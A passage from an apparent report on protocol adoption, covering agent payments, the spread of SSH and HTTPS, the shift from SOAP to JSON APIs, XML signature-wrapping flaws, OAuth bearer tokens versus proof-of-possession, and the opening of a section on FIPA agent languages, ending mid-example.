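The European figures for Visa and Mastercard come from *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026). Birch notes that registering an agent with a card network does not prove what its owner authorised. A bank that can accept agent payments may also have handled very few of them.

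x402 has the largest published count, but the payments are tiny. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reported 136.7 million payments on Base, a blockchain, worth $44.1 million in total. That averages 32 cents each. The study behind those figures also found that payment totals offer little evidence that sellers delivered anything. In its common form, x402's signature covers the amount and the recipient but not the goods, so it resembles the payment half of SET's signature without the order half.

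These schemes may end up working together. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, October 2026) predicted that no single protocol would win. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are trying to make their schemes compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). Mastercard has also built a tool on x402 that can carry card payments (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents are shopping like never before*).

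Few people will dispute a 32-cent charge, but Meta told investors that purchases through its Muse agent averaged more than $200. *AI代理耗費五千萬美元加密貨幣 交易責任歸屬難題浮現* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, quotes a Mastercard executive who argued that cards suit larger purchases where the buyer may need credit or a way to dispute the charge. The report found no settled answer to who pays when an agent makes a bad purchase on a blockchain. Card companies can set who pays in their rules, as they did for 3-D Secure and chip cards. EMVCo is now asking for comments on its draft framework for card payments by agents.

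## How SSH and HTTPS displaced less safe protocols

Safer protocols sometimes displace less safe ones. SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol for logging in to remote computers, displaced telnet and rsh, which had much weaker protection. HTTPS, HTTP carried over TLS, displaced plain HTTP. SSH spread around the world within months of its release in 1995. HTTPS dates from about 1994, and online shops used it for card payments from the start, but it carried only a minority of web traffic for about twenty years.

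### How SSH logs a user in

Telnet sent passwords across the network as readable text. According to *The SSH Transport Layer Protocol*, a 1997 magazine article, even a novice could capture them with a program called a sniffer. Another program, rsh, could let listed computers connect without a password, which made it vulnerable to attackers who could forge an address. Tatu Ylönen, a researcher at Helsinki University of Technology, wrote SSH after a password-sniffing attack on the university's network.

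Suppose an engineer at Northfield Water logs in to a server at a pumping station. Ylönen (1996), in *SSH*, describes how version 1 worked:

1. The server sends the engineer's program two public keys. The "host key" stays the same for years, while the server replaces the other key every hour.
2. Her program compares the host key with the one it stored for this server on an earlier visit.
3. It picks a random session key, encrypts it with both public keys and sends it.
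4. The server decrypts the session key and returns an encrypted confirmation. Only a computer with the matching private keys could do this, so her program now knows it has reached the right server.
5. The engineer sends her password over the encrypted connection. Alternatively, she can use a key pair of her own, in which case the server encrypts a random number with her public key and her program proves that it could decrypt it.

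The hourly key protects old sessions. An attacker who records the traffic and steals the host key a year later still can't decrypt that traffic, because the server never saved the hourly key to disk.

### Trust on first use

The second step works only if the engineer's program has connected to the server before. X.400 and SET solved this problem with certificates, which somebody had to issue after checking identities. Ylönen noted that no such system existed for servers in 1996. SSH therefore normally accepted an unfamiliar host key and stored it for next time, a practice now called trust on first use. Cautious users could configure it to refuse unknown servers.

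An attacker who intercepts the engineer's first connection can pass off his own key as the server's. To avoid detection, he then has to intercept every later connection, because the first one that reaches the real server will return a different key. Someone who starts eavesdropping after the first visit can't read the traffic. Telnet gave no protection in either case, so SSH was an improvement even where nobody checked the first key.

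### Why one administrator could switch alone

The same administrator often controlled both the server and the computers that connected to it, so she could install SSH on them without asking anyone outside the organisation and leave telnet running until her colleagues had switched. On most Unix systems, installing it took three commands. Every login over SSH was safer immediately, whereas a signature on an email was of little use until the recipient's software could check it.

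SSH also made some work easier. It could display programs from the remote computer on the user's own screen without extra setup, and because it compressed data, it could be faster than telnet over long distances. Ylönen reported a delay of about a second when starting it on ordinary computers. He had founded a company to sell SSH by then, but its early adoption supports his account. *History of SSH* estimates that 20,000 people in 50 countries were using it by the end of 1995, less than six months after its release.

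### Repairing version 1

SSH version 1 had a weak defence against tampering. It added a checksum called CRC32 to each packet before encrypting it. CRC32 is meant to catch accidental errors and uses no secret key, so anyone can calculate the right value for altered data. Ylönen assumed that the encryption would prevent an attacker from exploiting this, but in 1998 researchers showed that an attacker could still insert data into some sessions.

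Ylönen was already working on a replacement, version 2, in 1996. It used a hash made with a secret key, much like SNMPv3's, and changed its encryption keys periodically. Fixing version 1's faults required making version 2 incompatible with it. The IETF published version 2 as a standard in 2006, and machugram's *The True History of SSH* describes it as universal today. Version 2 can use certificates for servers but doesn't require them, so trust on first use remains.

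### Stolen sessions and the surveillance disclosures

Until about 2010, many large websites used HTTPS only for the login page. After a user logged in, the site gave her browser a cookie, a short piece of data that the browser sent with every later request to identify her. The cookie was a bearer token, so anyone who had it could use her account. The browser sent it unencrypted, and on open wifi anyone nearby could copy it.

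In October 2010, *Firesheep* (codebutler, 2010) announced a browser extension of the same name that did this automatically. It listed the names and photographs of people on the same network, and double-clicking a person opened their account. Tools released in 2007, 2008 and 2009 had exploited the same weakness, but mostly specialists used them. People downloaded Firesheep more than 129,000 times in just over a day, according to codebutler's *Firesheep, a day later*.

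Facebook offered HTTPS as an option three months after Firesheep's release. *Building More Secure Applications for Users* (Rice, 2011) mentioned public wifi as a reason to use it. More than a third of users had turned it on by July 2013, when Facebook made it the default (Facebook, *Secure browsing by default*, 2013). Firesheep explains only part of the shift to HTTPS, because Gmail had already made it the default in January 2010. Schillace (2010) wrote in *Default https access for Gmail* that Google had left it optional until then because encryption could slow mail down.

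In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which showed that governments were collecting internet traffic on a huge scale. The IETF's *Security and Pervasive Monitoring* (2013) acknowledged that the designers of many protocols had not anticipated surveillance on that scale. In Farrell and Tschofenig's *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (May 2014), the IETF declared such monitoring an attack that protocol designers should counter where possible. Stephen Farrell recalls in the RFC Editor's *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* that the short document drew more than 1,000 emails. Firesheep had mainly given sites a reason to protect accounts, but the disclosures gave even a news site with no logins a reason to encrypt its pages.

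### Free certificates from Let's Encrypt

A website needs a certificate before browsers will accept its HTTPS connections. In 2015 the five largest certification authorities charged an average of $178 a year for one domain (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, *Let's Encrypt*, 2019). The owner also had to create a key, prove control of the domain, install the certificate and repeat the work when it expired. Installation alone often took administrators more than an hour. A 2013 survey found that only 45 percent of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured.

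Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certification authority, opened to the public in December 2015. It charges nothing, and software does all the work:

1. A program on the web server asks for a certificate for, say, pumps.example.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a random value, which the program publishes on the site.
3. Let's Encrypt fetches the value, which shows that the program controls the site, and issues a certificate valid for 90 days.
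4. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires.

Aas and colleagues, who include the founders of Let's Encrypt, argue that its low price and its automation depended on each other. Let's Encrypt could not have paid staff to check millions of free certificates, and a hosting company could not easily have automated certificates for all its customers if it had to pay for each one.

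Browsers accepted Let's Encrypt certificates from the start because IdenTrust, an established authority, had vouched for Let's Encrypt. A rival design called DANE, published in 2012, let sites announce their keys through DNSSEC. It stalled because websites and browser makers each waited for the other to adopt it.

By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates, and its parent organisation had spent only about $3 million the previous year. About 35 percent of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular used it. Yet these sites accounted for less than 4 percent of the new secure connections that users of Firefox's test version made, because the busiest sites mostly bought certificates elsewhere. Let's Encrypt therefore explains the growth in encrypted sites much better than the growth in encrypted browsing, which depended more on companies like Facebook.

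### Pressure and rewards from browser makers

Browser makers gave larger sites other reasons to switch. They supported HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP, only over encrypted connections, although the standard allows unencrypted use. They also restricted new features to HTTPS, including service workers, which let a web page work offline. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) attributes the growth among top sites partly to demand for such features. Google Search also gave HTTPS sites a slight ranking advantage.

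Site owners had worried that HTTPS would slow their pages and reduce their search traffic and advertising income. According to Justia's notes from a 2017 Google conference, all three improved at the news site CNET after it switched. Google had an interest in inviting a company whose switch had gone well, but the example at least showed that a large ad-supported site could switch without losing money.

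In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began to warn people who were about to type passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages. Chrome extended its "Not Secure" label to all HTTP pages in 2018. The warnings helped spread HTTPS, but they were also partly a result of its spread, since a label on every HTTP page would have meant little in 2015, when people saw such pages all day.

### Adoption from 2015 to 2026

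*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gives the longest series of figures, from Chrome. The other figures below come from Felt and colleagues, Aas and colleagues, and Google's October 2026 announcement.

| Date | What Google counted in Chrome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Page loads over HTTPS | About 30–45% |
| February 2017 | Page loads over HTTPS, United States | 63% on Windows, 57% on Android |
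| February 2017 | Page loads over HTTPS, Japan | 36% on Windows, 26% on Android |
| 2019 | Page loads over HTTPS | 72–95% |
| Around 2020 | Page loads over HTTPS | About 95–99% |
| October 2025 | Page loads over HTTPS, public sites only | Nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows, over 99% on Android and Mac |
| October 2026 | Desktop users who see no HTTP warning in a week | Nearly 95% |

Page loads are an imperfect measure of HTTPS adoption. Felt and colleagues describe two people who search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine unencrypted pages. HTTPS accounts for 10 percent of page loads for the person who opens each result in a new tab, but 50 percent for the one who returns to Google after each page. Page loads also give more weight to popular sites. In February 2017, only 40 percent of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS, and 10 percent used it by default.

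The rise since 2015 is far too large for these problems to explain, but its causes overlapped so much in time that nobody can say how much each contributed.

### What browsers do with unencrypted sites now

In October 2026 Google finished rolling out a stronger warning to all Chrome users, which asks their permission before the browser opens an unencrypted public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, explain that Chrome's old warning label appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data. They add that the label never appeared when a brief HTTP connection redirected to a secure page, even though an attacker could still hijack that connection.

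*Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the browser asks again about a site only if the user has not visited it for at least two weeks. Chrome makes an exception for private addresses such as 192.168.0.1, which many home routers use. Nobody owns such an address on the public internet, so no authority can issue a trusted certificate for it. Users can switch the warning off. Other browsers have similar modes, but Google says Chrome is the first to turn one on by default for everyone.

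Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic a year before the change. Thompson and colleagues found that for many of them, switching to HTTPS wasn't especially hard but had received no attention.

Browser makers can also force changes on sites that already use HTTPS. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, gives websites until 15 March 2027 to replace certificates that depend on one type of certification authority key, as part of a move to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. After that date, Chrome will show a full-page warning to users who visit a site that still uses such a certificate.

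### Conditions that SSH and HTTPS share

Adopters of SSH and HTTPS did not have to wait for anyone else. The same administrator installed both the SSH client and server, and a website's visitors already had browsers that supported HTTPS. Adopting SSH also took much less work than moving to SNMPv3, and HTTPS became similarly easy once Let's Encrypt automated certificates.

Cost was only part of the reason HTTPS took so much longer than SSH to spread. An administrator whose telnet password leaked had to deal with the break-in herself, so she had good reason to install SSH without outside pressure. When someone stole a Facebook session, the user suffered most of the harm, while Facebook would have paid for the encryption. Firesheep made that harm embarrassing for websites, and browser makers later put sites with unencrypted pages at a commercial disadvantage. They had this power because nearly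 everyone reaches the web through a few companies' browsers.

### What HTTPS leaves unprotected

HTTPS shows that a browser has reached the server for a particular domain, but not that the domain's owner is honest. A thief who registers northfield-orders.example can get a valid certificate for it in minutes. By 2019, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate legitimate sites to steal passwords, used HTTPS by some measures.

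Let's Encrypt used to check domains against Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing certificates, but it stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that a certification authority can't monitor what a site publishes, and that the only penalty it can impose is too broad. For example, withdrawing a news site's certificate because of one malicious advertisement would cut off the whole site.

For an "extended validation" certificate, the authority also verifies the organisation behind the site, and browsers used to display this prominently. Researchers found that people didn't notice or understand the difference, and Chrome, Firefox and Safari removed the special display. So even within HTTPS, the simpler check of domain control largely displaced a richer check of identity, though few visitors had been using it.

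HTTPS also does not normally identify the user. When Okafor logs in to the pump supplier's website, the certificate identifies the supplier to her, but the supplier still identifies her only by her password and then by a cookie. Encryption prevents the Firesheep attack, but malicious software on her computer can still steal the cookie.

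## How JSON over HTTP displaced SOAP, and signed requests gave way to bearer tokens

Programs also use the web to send requests to one another, as when Northfield's purchasing software orders pumps from a supplier's server. In the early 2000s, IBM, Microsoft and other large software companies promoted a protocol for this called SOAP. A family of companion standards, nicknamed WS-*, let programs sign SOAP messages, confirm their delivery and undo transactions that failed halfway. Most web developers eventually sent short JSON messages over HTTP instead, with none of these features. OAuth, the protocol that lets one program act for a user on another company's server, changed in a similar way. Under version 1.0, programs normally signed every request, but version 2.0, published in 2012, lets them send a plain bearer token instead.

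### One order in SOAP

A SOAP message is a document in XML, a text format that puts each piece of data between named tags. The message's body holds the order, and its header holds information for the software that handles it. Northfield's order for 40 pumps might look like this, with long values cut and some required tags left out:

```
<Envelope>
  <Header>
    <Security>
      <BinarySecurityToken>Northfield's certificate</BinarySecurityToken>
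      <Timestamp Id="time">
        <Expires>2026-12-07T10:05:00Z</Expires>
      </Timestamp>
      <Signature>
        <Reference URI="#time">hash of the timestamp</Reference>
        <Reference URI="#order">hash of the body</Reference>
        <SignatureValue>MEUC...</SignatureValue>
      </Signature>
    </Security>
    <Sequence>
      <MessageNumber>7</MessageNumber>
    </Sequence>
    <CoordinationContext>...</CoordinationContext>
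  </Header>
  <Body Id="order">
    <Item>P-200 pump</Item>
    <Quantity>40</Quantity>
    <TotalUSD>12000</TotalUSD>
  </Body>
</Envelope>
```

The "Security" block follows WS-Security. The certificate identifies Northfield, and the signature covers the expiry time and the order. WS-Security also lets the sender encrypt individual parts, so Northfield could hide the price from a haulier that reads the message on its way to the supplier. The signature stays in the message, so the supplier can keep it as evidence.

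The message number is part of WS-ReliableMessaging. The supplier's software acknowledges the numbers it has received, and Northfield's software resends any that are missing. If the acknowledgement gets lost instead of the order, Northfield's software resends message 7, and the supplier's software recognises the number and drops the second copy. Like an X.400 receipt, the acknowledgement shows that the order was delivered, not that the supplier has accepted it.

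WS-AtomicTransaction uses the coordination block. Suppose Northfield also needs to hire a crane, and the pumps are no use without it. A coordinator program asks the pump supplier and the crane company to prepare. If both agree, it tells them to commit, and if either refuses, it tells both to undo their preparations. Both companies have to hold their stock while they wait, which few would do for software run by a company they don't know. A companion standard, WS-BusinessActivity, suits separate companies better, because each finishes its part immediately and provides a way to cancel it later.

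Finally, the supplier can use WS-Policy to publish machine-readable requirements, such as a signature and an expiry time on every order. Northfield's software could then add them without a programmer's help.

Of the six kinds of safety feature, these standards offered identity, a record and a form of revocation. They could also express authority, because a message could include a signed statement of what its sender was allowed to do. They had no standard way to show that Okafor had approved the order.

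### The same order in JSON

As JSON over HTTP, the order is a short request with a bearer token and one line of data:

```
{ "item": "P-200 pump", "quantity": 40, "total_usd": 12000 }
```

Developers usually call this kind of interface "REST", after a style that Roy Fielding, one of HTTP's designers, described in 2000. Under REST, every order has its own web address, and programs act on the order with HTTP's verbs. GET reads an order, and a supplier might let buyers cancel one with DELETE, though HTTP does not require this. *RESTful Web Services vs. "Big" Web Services* (Pautasso, Zimmermann and Leymann, 2008) compared the two approaches task by task. The table below applies that comparison to Northfield's order.

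| Task | SOAP with WS-* | JSON over HTTP |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the order and verify the server | WS-Security or TLS | TLS |
| Sign the order | WS-Security | Nobody |
| Resend lost orders and drop duplicates | WS-ReliableMessaging | Nobody, unless developers write their own code |
| Commit or undo several orders together | WS-AtomicTransaction | Nobody, unless developers write their own code |
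| State security requirements | WS-Policy | Written documentation |
| Describe the fields of an order | WSDL, a format that software can read | Written documentation |

TLS replaced less of WS-Security than the first row suggests. SOAP messages could travel over HTTP, email or a company's internal message queues, and a single message might cross several of these. WS-Security's designers therefore could not assume an encrypted connection from end to end, so they put the protection in the message itself. A JSON request usually goes straight to the supplier's server over HTTPS, so TLS protects it all the way, but the supplier has no signed order to keep afterwards.

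### Why developers switched

In 2003 the publisher Tim O'Reilly reported that Amazon offered its product data through both SOAP and plain HTTP, and that plain HTTP accounted for 85 percent of the use. Both versions returned XML at the time, so the preference for simple requests came before JSON.

Pautasso and colleagues give several reasons for the shift from SOAP to REST. Every major programming language already had software for HTTP, and most company firewalls let web traffic through. Developers could try out a REST service from an ordinary browser. Early SOAP products often failed to work together. Converting XML into a program's own data structures was slow and caused many errors, and Java's developers needed several attempts to produce a stable tool for it.

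The comparison also used the number of choices as a measure of complexity. A team had to make ten technical decisions under either approach, but it had at least 25 options to consider with WS-* and at least 17 with REST. Five of the REST decisions had only one option, which in some cases was to build the feature yourself. REST was much simpler in those cases if a team didn't need the feature, but more work than WS-* if it did.

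Pautasso and his co-authors made a reasonable case for WS-*. They had found on their own projects that good tools hid most of the complexity, and that developers could build services without studying the specifications. They recommended REST for quick connections between websites, and WS-* for long-lived business systems that needed its features. One of them worked at IBM, which sold WS-* software, but they were right to warn that adding such features to a REST service later, in a way that worked with other companies' software, would be "no simple matter".

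SOAP without the WS-* extras did much the same job as XML sent over plain HTTP. Developers therefore often left SOAP because basic SOAP was burdensome, just as users left X.400 because of faults unrelated to its signatures. Unlike X.400's signatures, however, WS-Security was used in practice. Amazon's cloud service accepted signed SOAP commands, as did Eucalyptus, free private-cloud software with about 25,000 installations in 2011.

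### How to fool an XML signature

Those two services also provide some of the best evidence against rich protocols. An XML signature can cover one part of a document and identify that part by its label, wherever it appears in the document. In 2005 McIntosh and Austel described an attack, now known as signature wrapping, that exploits this.

Suppose a thief obtains a copy of Northfield's signed order. He moves the signed body, unchanged, into a new element in the header. Then he writes a body of his own, which sends the pumps to his rented warehouse:

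```
Header
  Signature, refers to "order"
  Wrapper
    Body Id="order"   40 pumps to Northfield     <- the signature check reads this
Body Id="new"         40 pumps to 12 Dock Road   <- the ordering software reads this
```

The code that checks the signature looks up the part labelled "order", which is the original, and reports that the signature is valid. The ordering software then reads the message's body, which is the thief's. The attack works without breaking the cryptography because the two pieces of code read the same document differently.

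In *All Your Clouds are Belong to us*, Somorovsky, Heiderich and colleagues (2011) tried this on Amazon's cloud. They took the signature from one request for the status of a customer's virtual machines and reused it to start and stop machines and create new login keys. An attack from 2009 had worked only during the five minutes before the message expired. The 2011 team removed this limit by duplicating the timestamp as well as the body. In one variant, they needed only the customer's certificate, which is public. Amazon's software didn't check that incoming messages had the correct structure, so the team could add and move parts freely. Eucalyptus was vulnerable to the older form of the attack.

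SAML is an XML format for signed statements about people. Many organisations use it for single sign-on, where an employee logs in once with an "identity provider" that vouches for her to other websites. *On Breaking SAML* (2012), by Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues, found critical wrapping flaws in 11 of 14 SAML products. These included Salesforce, a large provider of business software, and an IBM device sold to protect XML services. An attacker could register as an ordinary customer of the identity provider, take a signed statement about himself, even an expired one, and add a forged statement about somebody else. Encryption did not help because he was entitled to read his own statement.

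The researchers gave two causes. First, XML allows a signature and the text it covers to be in many places, whereas OpenPGP and similar formats use one hash of the whole document. Second, in most of the products, the code that checked the signature returned only whether it was valid, not which text it covered.

The companies repaired these flaws, Somorovsky said in *Be whoever you want to be* (2012), a university press release. But the problem has returned in newer software. In March 2025 GitHub's security researchers reported that ruby-saml, a popular login library, read each document with two XML parsers that could interpret it differently. Anyone with one valid signature from an organisation could log in as any of its users. Two months later the developers of samlify, a similar JavaScript library, fixed a signature-wrapping flaw.

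Signature wrapping is a stronger argument against flexible signature formats than against signatures themselves. In the Amazon case, an attacker with one captured message gained about as much as he would from a stolen bearer token. The SAML flaws were worse than the risk of a stolen bearer token, because the attacker could start from his own account without stealing anything. Simpler formats have had serious flaws too. In 2015 a researcher showed that several libraries for signed JSON tokens accepted a forged token if it named "none" as its signature method. The 2011 study also found a flaw in Amazon's ordinary web shop that exposed customers' passwords, which also gave access to their cloud accounts.

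Amazon kept signed requests when developers moved away from SOAP. Its cloud still requires a signature on most requests, made with a secret key that Amazon and the customer share. Amazon's developer tools do the signing, so most programmers never see it.

### From OAuth 1.0 to OAuth 2.0

Before OAuth, a website that wanted a user's data from another site often asked for her password to that site. OAuth replaces the password with a token. Suppose Northfield's online bookkeeping service needs to read its orders at the pump supplier. Okafor logs in at the supplier's site and approves the access, and the supplier gives the bookkeeping service a token.

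A group of web developers published OAuth 1.0 in 2007. With it, the service held two secrets, one for itself and one that came with the token, and used them to sign each request:

1. It joined the HTTP verb, the address, the request's parameters in sorted order, the time and a random number into one long string.
2. It computed a hash from the string and the two secrets.
3. It sent the hash with the request, and the supplier repeated the calculation with its own copies of the secrets.

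Before HTTPS became common, signing was valuable because someone watching the traffic on open wifi could read a signed request but could not forge a different one. However, both sides had to build exactly the same string to hash. If the service encoded a space differently from the supplier, the hashes did not match and the request failed.

OAuth 1.0's signature protected less than the signature on Northfield's order would. It did not cover JSON bodies, which would have held the quantity of pumps, or the supplier's reply. Like SNMPv3's hash, it relied on shared secrets, so it could not have proved to an outsider that Northfield sent the order.

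OAuth 2.0 dropped the calculation, which weakened identity. The service sends its token over TLS, as in the JSON order above. In exchange, developers got better control of authority, meaning what a token could do. A token has a "scope", which might let the bookkeeping service read orders but not place them. It can also expire, perhaps after an hour, and the service then uses a second credential, called a refresh token, to get a new one.

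### Hammer's objection and the replies

Eran Hammer edited the OAuth 2.0 specification for three years and more than two dozen drafts. He resigned in June 2012, had his name removed from the document, and explained why a month later in *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell* (2012). He objected that version 2.0 had no signatures and relied entirely on TLS, which made its tokens "inherently less secure as specified". Version 2.0 also stopped tying each token to the program that received it, so any program that obtained a token could use it.

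Hammer's objection to OAuth 2.0 was that it had too many options, not that it was too simple. He called it "WS-* bad". In his account, the web developers who had created OAuth 1.0 left the working group during its second year, and those who remained mostly wanted something they could fit to large companies' existing systems. The group could not agree on a required type of token, or even on what a signed token should achieve, so it left such choices open. Hammer thought an expert could build a secure system with OAuth 2.0 but most developers would not, and he predicted major security failures within a couple of years.

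OAuth 2.0 only partly fits the pattern of a simple protocol displacing a richer one. Its requests were simpler than OAuth 1.0's, but its specification was more complicated. Most developers dealt only with the requests, and Google already required OAuth 2.0 for many of its services.

Weeden (2012), in *OAuth 2.0 Musings*, gave the fullest reply. He disclosed that he was an architect of an IBM product that supported both versions of OAuth. He argued that companies already have to protect passwords and keys, in storage and in transit, and that a bearer token is one more credential of the same kind. He said signatures would force every developer to use a special library, and his customers did not think the added safety justified this. He also pointed out that Facebook's interface was popular although it followed an old draft of the standard. A supplier that wanted more protection could still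 ask a program to send its own credentials along with the token.

*OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens*, a reply to one of Hammer's earlier articles, concluded that OAuth 2.0 already dealt with the attacks he had listed, but left open whether programs needed a second layer of protection in case TLS failed. A program that doesn't check certificates will send its token to an impostor's server even if it uses TLS. *OAuth2 Security* (2013), a developer's blog post, complained that programmers who searched for help with certificate errors mostly found instructions for turning the checks off. The post called for signed tokens as an alternative, but no specification for them existed.

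Both sides argued mainly about tokens in transit. Weeden's argument became stronger as HTTPS spread and its tools improved, but stored tokens remained a risk.

### The theft of the Drift tokens

Drift is an agent that chats with visitors on companies' websites and passes sales leads to the companies' staff. Its owner, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that let Drift read and update the customer records those companies kept in Salesforce. In August 2025 someone stole the tokens.

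*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings of Google's investigators. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* quoted one of the investigators, who knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Both descriptions may be accurate, since Google was counting possible victims and Salesforce has a great many customers.

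According to another investigator, a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the thieves access to the tokens of every organisation that had connected Drift. A program then automated the theft at each one. The thieves needed no passwords, and Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) points out that a token also bypasses the second check, such as a code sent to a phone, that often protects a login.

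On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, and Google said the attacks then stopped. But the thefts had begun 12 days earlier, and revoking the tokens did not invalidate the passwords the thieves had already copied. The thieves had deleted their query jobs, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could look up what had been taken. On 28 August Google said the thieves had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen.

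The theft fits Hammer's complaint that any program can use a stolen token, but OAuth 1.0 might not have prevented it. Salesloft later said that the attackers had reached Drift's cloud systems and taken the tokens there. To sign requests under OAuth 1.0, Drift would have needed its signing secrets on the same systems, and the attackers could have copied them along with the tokens. A key helps most when it sits in hardware that signs requests without releasing it. With such hardware, the attackers would have had to send every request through Drift's systems, where Salesloft could have cut them off.

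### Proof of possession returns

Engineers at the IETF wanted to replace bearer tokens from the start. *OAuth 2.0 Security*, an early IETF draft, recorded that there had "always been the desire" for tokens that require a key. A later draft, *OAuth 2.0 Proof-of-Possession* (Bradley, Hunt and colleagues, 2019), described how a server should distribute such keys to programs. It reached its seventh version but never became a standard.

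The design that succeeded lets each program make its own key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, specify it. For Northfield's bookkeeping service, it works like this:

1. The service creates a key pair and proves that it holds the private key when it asks for a token.
2. The server ties the token to the public key.
3. With each request, the service sends the token and a short signed note. The note contains the HTTP verb, the address, the time, a hash of the token and an identifier that the service never uses twice.
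4. The supplier checks the signature against the key tied to the token, and can reject a note whose identifier it has already seen.

With DPoP, the client sends a signed note with each request. A thief who has only the token can't produce this note, so DPoP restores proof of who is using the token. But the signature doesn't cover the body of the request, so if a service ordered pumps, the signature wouldn't show whether it had asked for four or 40. DPoP relies on TLS to protect the contents.

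Banks have gone furthest in requiring this protection. FAPI 2.0, a version of OAuth for financial services, accepts only tokens tied to a key, through either DPoP or a certificate in the TLS connection. Semicolony's online reference page *Demonstrating Proof of Possession* lists Auth0 and Okta, which run login systems for other companies, as supporting DPoP alongside bearer tokens. Bearer tokens remain the usual choice elsewhere. DPoP requires changes to the client program, the server that issues tokens and the server that accepts them, which often belong to different companies.

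In January 2025 the IETF updated its advice in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), which drew on 12 years of experience with OAuth 2.0 and withdrew support for some of the protocol's less secure options. Programs must no longer collect a user's password and exchange it for a token, which the 2012 standard had allowed. The document recommends tying tokens to keys and limiting each token to a particular server, but requires neither for ordinary access tokens. By December 2025 Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2025) were already drafting additions, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, to cover newly discovered attacks.

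Some parts of OAuth went almost unused for years. Practically nobody had implemented OAuth's automatic registration of new programs before MCP required it, according to a November 2025 observation by the engineer Kenton Varda, quoted by Willison.

### Idempotency keys and signed HTTP messages

Two further retrofits replace parts of WS-*. The first deals with duplicate orders. If Northfield's connection drops before the supplier replies, its software can't tell whether the order arrived. Sending it again might bring 80 pumps. Stripe, a payment company, popularised a simple remedy, the idempotency key:

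```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Idempotency-Key: 8e03978e-40d5-43e8

{ "item": "P-200 pump", "quantity": 40, "total_usd": 12000 }
```

Northfield's software picks a new random key for each order and reuses it if it has to resend the order. The supplier stores the key with its reply. If the key arrives again, the supplier returns the stored reply instead of creating a second order. One extra line in the request provides much of the protection that WS-ReliableMessaging's message numbers did.

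A supplier can offer idempotency keys without waiting for anyone else, and it benefits directly because duplicate payments lead to refunds and complaints. Payment companies adopted the keys well before the IETF had finished a standard, so details such as how long a supplier stores a key vary between companies, and developers have to follow each company's documentation.

The second retrofit brings back signed messages. The IETF published *HTTP Message Signatures*, also known as RFC 9421, in February 2024. The sender lists the parts of the request that it is signing, and includes a hash of the body among them:

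```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: pumps.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:X48E9q...:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@target-uri" "content-digest");
    created=1796637600;keyid="purchasing-agent-7"
Signature: sig1=:K2qGT5...:

{ "item": "P-200 pump", "quantity": 40, "total_usd": 12000 }
```

If someone changes 40 to 400, the body no longer matches the hash, and if they also replace the hash, the signature check fails. The supplier can also sign its reply and include Northfield's signature in what it signs, which ties the reply to this order. With a public-key signature on each message, both companies would have evidence to show an outsider, as they would have had with WS-Security.

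The design avoids the easiest form of signature wrapping, because an HTTP request has only one body and the sender can't hide a second one in a wrapper. But its users still choose which parts to sign. A supplier that accepts a signature over the address alone, without the body's hash, has no protection against a changed quantity. Companies that want to exchange signed orders therefore have to agree on which parts to sign, how to find each other's keys and what a signed reply commits the supplier to. Early users include web bots that sign their requests to identify themselves to sites. They need much less agreement, because a site only has to learn which bot is calling.

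## How web-based protocols replaced FIPA's agent language

Two companies that exchange signed orders still have to agree on what each reply commits them to. In the 1990s researchers tried to settle this for software agents by giving every message a label with a standard meaning, such as "propose" or "refuse". The best-known result, FIPA's agent communication language, became a standard in 2002 but saw little commercial use. Its nearest counterpart today is A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol AI agents use to pass tasks to one another over the web. A2A relies on language models to infer most of the meaning from ordinary prose.

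### Messages that act

Agent languages borrowed the idea of speech acts from philosophy. A speech act is a sentence that does something instead of describing something, as when a supplier makes a promise by saying "I promise to deliver on Friday". A message in an agent language therefore has a label, called the performative, that identifies the act, and the content is separate. "Deliver 40 pumps" could be the content of a request, a proposal or a refusal.

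KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) came out of a US Defense Department research programme and was the first such language that many projects shared. Its performatives included "tell" and "ask-if". But each project interpreted them a little differently, so agents from different projects could not communicate with one another.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a Geneva non-profit with 56 member companies and universities in 2002, tried to prevent such dialects by defining every performative in formal logic. It started from a language that France Télécom had developed. In its message-structure standard, FIPA (2002) lists 13 fields. Northfield Water's purchasing agent could have used most of them to ask for offers on 40 pumps:

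```
(cfp
  :sender (agent-identifier :name northfield-buyer)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name pump-supplier))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name pump-supplier)
        (sell P-200 40))
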